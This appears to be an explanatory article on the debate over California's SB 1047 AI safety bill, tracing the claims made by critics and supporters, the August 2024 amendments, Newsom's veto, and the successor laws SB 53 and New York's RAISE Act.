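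The June definition of a shutdown was not that clear. It covered stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Only the part about derivatives mentioned control. Ramaswamy concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down every covered model, even those it did not control. Brookings, which was otherwise critical of the bill's opponents, found the wording ambiguous and did not count this complaint as a plain misrepresentation.

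Wiener's reading is still the better one. The bill classed an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the amendment's wording about control would have applied to a copy that a stranger had downloaded. Committee staff also wrote that the amendment was meant to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control. But a company deciding whether to release a $100 million model would have wanted more certainty than a probable reading offered. In August, legislators added "controlled by a developer" to the line about covered models too.

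Ramaswamy's other objections to the shutdown duty were weaker. He wrote that developers would have to build a kill switch into all models, because they could not know before training whether a model would be covered. But a company generally knows in advance whether it will spend $100 million on computing power. He also feared that hackers would exploit the switch, like a backdoor in encryption. Staff had explained that a developer could build the capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, rather than the model itself, so being able to turn off its own servers could be enough.

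The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill helped open models. Wiener pointed to a new advisory committee on open source and a seat for the open-source community on the board that would supervise the Division. Ramaswamy answered that the bill contained no actual protections, and that the committee's guidelines might become another standard that open-source developers could fail to meet. He was right about the lack of protections, since even the tax credits that the committee was to study would have needed separate legislation. His fear of the guidelines seems misplaced, because the bill limited them to evaluating open-source models that "lack the ability to cause or enable critical harms", which are the models least likely to concern the Attorney General.

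The rules on release posed a more serious difficulty for open models, because a developer's safeguards also had to cover derivatives that other people had fine-tuned. Brookings notes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If testing showed that an open model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would have struggled to argue that such easily removed safeguards were reasonable, and the bill might well have prohibited the release. Wiener could defend that result as the purpose of the bill, but it is harder to reconcile with his assurance that SB 1047 "does nothing to stifle the power of open source model development".

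## From the letter to the veto and the laws that followed, July 2024 to 2026

A few days after publishing his letter, Wiener told Fortune that the fight over SB 1047 was like "Jets vs Sharks", the rival gangs of *West Side Story*. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he said. Goldman, who reported the remark, thought the comparison hid how serious the disagreement was, and some of the people in her article belonged to neither side. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable. But Jernite thought the bill's drafters had misunderstood who trains large models, because public bodies, philanthropic organizations and coalitions of researchers do so as well as big companies.

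### The claims after July

On 6 August NVCA (2024), the trade association of American venture capital firms, repeated the warning about jail to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which was due to consider the bill next. It sent her a list of "excessively harsh penalties" that developers might face for failing to make the required certifications. The first was "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities". This is closer to a16z's introduction to its June Q&A than to YC's letter, because it mentions a false statement. But the association was wrong to list imprisonment as a penalty for failing to certify. A company that never filed a certificate would have broken the bill's rules, but it would not have committed perjury, because nobody would have sworn to anything false.

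The association also seems to have worked from an old copy of the bill. It quoted a duty to rule out a "hazardous capability", which appears to come from the exemption legislators had removed in June. It placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, although Goldman had already described it in July as part of the Government Operations Agency. It still calculated fines from all development costs except labor, although fines in the June text were based only on the cost of computing power.

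Other critics made much stronger claims, including one quoted by Brookings that the Division would be able to "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

Members of Congress mostly had other complaints. Zoe Lofgren, a House Democrat from San Jose, wrote to Wiener in early August that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. Wiener's reply of 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), listed nine other bills before the legislature that dealt with those harms and cited the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt's prediction that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens. The reply did not mention prison, which suggests Lofgren had not raised it.

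Wiener was as categorical about startups as he had been in July, writing that SB 1047 "does not apply to startups or smaller companies". This time he acknowledged that a model "overhauled at significant expense" could also be covered. He repeated that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, although its text still did not include that test.

Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed. Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight* on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047. The members had objected that developers would have to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had not yet produced. Gandhi answered that the bill did not require this and that NIST had released guidance in July. Gandhi was right about the requirement,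 since the final bill told developers only to "consider" such guidance, but overstated NIST's progress. Wiener had told Lofgren a few days earlier that the July document was a draft.

Shakeel Hashim and Lovely, in their article accusing a16z of lying, described how such claims gained authority as they spread. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, without disclosing that a16z had invested in her company. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, cited Li and the House Democrats when she announced her opposition to the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its letter opposing the bill. In this account, the complaints about open source and federal standards spread furthest, while the jail claim did not spread beyond YC.

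### The August amendments

Wiener amended the bill heavily on 15 August, when the Appropriations Committee passed it. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gives the wording that went to the governor.

The amended bill dropped the penalty of perjury, which YC, a16z, the venture capital association and Andrew Ng had all objected to. Wiener linked its removal to the public dispute. He said that opponents had misrepresented the provision and that a civil penalty would work well to deter lying to the government. A senior officer would still have signed an annual statement with much the same contents, now addressed to the Attorney General.

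That civil penalty is hard to find in the final bill. The enforcement section set fines for auditors and operators of computing clusters, but none specifically for a developer's false statement. The large fines for developers applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Calvin wrote that the statements would conform with existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies, so a lie that had not yet endangered anyone would have been deterred mostly by laws other than SB 1047. Brookings thought the change might make little difference in practice because prosecutors seldom win perjury convictions.

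Legislators added a minimum cost of $10 million to the fine-tuning test, which already required 3 × 10^25 operations. a16z had complained on 2 August that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost, and Wiener said the new minimum would protect startups that fine-tune open models. The timing suggests that the complaint and the change were connected, but Calvin credited no particular critic and said the aim was to protect the open-source ecosystem.

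The new dollar minimum would have made no difference at 2024 prices, when reaching the operation count cost about $42 million. It would have begun to matter if chips rented for less than about 48 cents an hour, or if the state lowered the operation count after 2027. These were the two ways small companies might eventually have come under the bill, and the amendment addressed both because no agency could change the dollar minimum.

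Legislators also used the $10 million figure in the definition of a "covered model derivative", where it made little sense. Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model met that definition only if the fine-tuning had cost *more* than $10 million and stayed within the limit on operations. Read literally, this excluded a copy that somebody had fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars to remove its safeguards. This was probably a drafting error, since developers still had to consider such modifications in their testing, but a company's lawyers would surely have noticed it.

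Of the amendments, the limits on lawsuits have the clearest origin. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had offered in a letter to support the bill if legislators moved from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement to a deterrence model". The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) dates the letter to 23 July and reports Wiener's statement that the amendments took the company's concerns into account. Brookings also says that Anthropic requested the limits, and calls them the most significant amendment.

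Brookings slightly overstates its effect, however, in saying that the Attorney General could now sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. In the California Legislature's final text, a similar condition applied to civil penalties but not to injunctions, which were a separate remedy. Any bodily injury or property damage met that condition, not only "critical" harm. Calvin noted that California courts already reserve injunctions for wrongs that threaten irreparable injury, so the state could not have obtained one easily.

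Anthropic had also objected to the Frontier Model Division, whose guidance it considered too prescriptive. The amendments abolished the Division and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would have updated the operation counts, issued safety guidance and regulated auditors. A board would still have overseen this work, but with nine members instead of five. a16z and Daniel Jeffries, the head of a small AI company, had also attacked the Division's powers. Jeffries told Goldman that nobody wanted "a small unelected board" setting vague standards. Calvin attributed the change to stakeholders' worries about "excessive institutional overhead".

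"Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout the bill. Courts have long used the new standard in injury cases, where it means the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill listed factors for judging it, including the quality of a developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies. Brookings thought that false claims about developers having to "prove" or "guarantee" safety had probably contributed to the change. That is an inference, but a plausible one, since a16z's Midha had made such a claim in June. Brookings also predicted that the change would lead to less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty. Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that "not all potential harms could be foreseen". This is about as close as the bill's sponsors came to conceding the worry behind YC's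 sentence about jail.

The clarification of "full shutdown" is harder to trace to one person. Li, Lofgren and a16z had all complained about the provision, and Wiener had assured Lofgren on 11 August that the bill "is clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. Legislators clarified the provision within weeks of that assurance, but Calvin's list does not include the change.

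Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports. The final text also brought the first outside audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

The amendments won over few opponents. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that they were "more about optics than substance" and would appease a couple of leading AI companies while doing little for academics and open source. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the bill had gained "flexibility and clarity", but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design. Anthropic (2024) was more positive, writing in a second letter that the bill could "meaningfully improve" society's ability to prevent serious risks from AI, though it still disliked the parts of the auditing rules that allowed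 enforcement before any harm.

### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by a final tally of 48–16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30–9. Announcements from Senator Scott Wiener's office gave slightly different counts, 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Nine senators voted against the bill, up from one in May, even though it had become milder.

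Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, he did not mention jail, perjury or startups (Newsom, 2024). The perjury clause had been gone for six weeks, so he had no reason to discuss it. His main objection conflicted with the startups' objection. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A bill that met this objection might have covered more small companies.

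Newsom's second objection was that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Midha, Ng and Jeffries had made a similar case for regulating uses of AI. Newsom also mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

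But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve or no role for the state.

Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he didn't include in his published message. Hashim and Lovely reported that a16z had hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist, which shows that the firm had access to Newsom but not that it changed his mind. Nothing in the message suggests that he believed the claims Wiener had disputed in July.

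Wiener was scathing about the veto message in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, summarizing its complaints as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He added that he would have welcomed Newsom's views while there was still time to amend the bill. He also said the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety on the international stage" and had forced the big AI labs to be specific about the protections they could offer.

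### Judgments of the campaign's honesty

Two days before the veto, Brookings urged Newsom to base his decision on the bill's actual text. It called the idea that SB 1047 directly applied to startups, small businesses and academics "potentially the most widespread misrepresentation." It slightly overstated its correction by saying that the bill exempted small startups, when it contained no such exemption. But Brookings also acknowledged that much of the debate reflected real disagreement and flaws in the bill. The May version, for example, would have let a company alter someone else's model indefinitely without ever becoming responsible for it.

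Hashim and Lovely were harsher, accusing a16z of "outright lies". They focused on the claims that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for harm and that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. They were right that the first claim was false. On the second, they relied on Wiener's statement that an amendment had made the matter "crystal clear", but Brookings judged the wording ambiguous.

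Lying also requires knowing that a statement is false, a distinction Wiener had drawn when explaining perjury. Hashim and Lovely had no direct evidence of what anyone at a16z believed, but they did offer a precedent. In November 2023, the firm had told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of understanding how AI models work internally, had been "resolved", a claim that Martin Casado, one of its partners, later retracted. The episode makes it easy to believe that the firm was careless with facts, and somewhat easier to believe that it acted in bad faith, but the errors over SB 1047 could also have come from people who read an old draft quickly and with hostility.

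Several critics thought that the arguments over misrepresentation did not address the bill's real faults. Ng told Goldman that he had given Wiener feedback and did not feel that the changes responded to it. Jeffries said he had read every version and that "the essence of the bill remains the same", with standards written in "a frustratingly vague way". He said this in July, and the August amendments met some of his objections, including the one about perjury. Ng preferred to regulate applications, so he disagreed with the bill's whole approach, and correcting YC's claims could not have answered that objection. Hashim and Lovely themselves accepted that there was a reasonable case against SB 1047, and named the writers Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as having made it in good faith.

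### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on the most advanced models, led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced back to SB 1047 and its veto. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

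The new law mainly requires disclosure. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, large companies must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations in redacted form and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. It therefore drops the part of SB 1047 that YC had criticized first, which made developers responsible for what other people do with their models.

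SB 53 also settled the dispute over startups by taking into account a company's revenue as well as the computing power used to train its model. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A startup with no revenue therefore has lighter obligations than Google, even if it trains a model just as big. This reassures startups, but it also means that a small company with a very capable model faces fewer checks, which is close to what Newsom had warned about in his veto message.

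The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The law does not rely on perjury for false statements, and it exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 1047 had no such explicit exemption. The exemption is narrower than the defense to perjury, though, because an honest but unreasonable belief does not qualify.

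Large frontier developers that break these rules face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far below SB 1047's maximum, which could have exceeded $10 million for a first violation. But the state can seek the new penalty for a false statement even if nobody was harmed. It could not have sought SB 1047's large fines in that case under the bill as it stood after August 2024.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version identified large developers by their spending on computing power, with a threshold of $100 million, much as SB 1047 had identified covered models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. The amended act lets the state's attorney general sue large developers that make false statements or fail to report as required, with civil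 penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The June version had allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

Anthropic, whose requests had done much to reshape SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) wrote that its support followed "careful consideration of the lessons learned" from the earlier bill. It still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but expected AI development to continue before Washington agreed on them.
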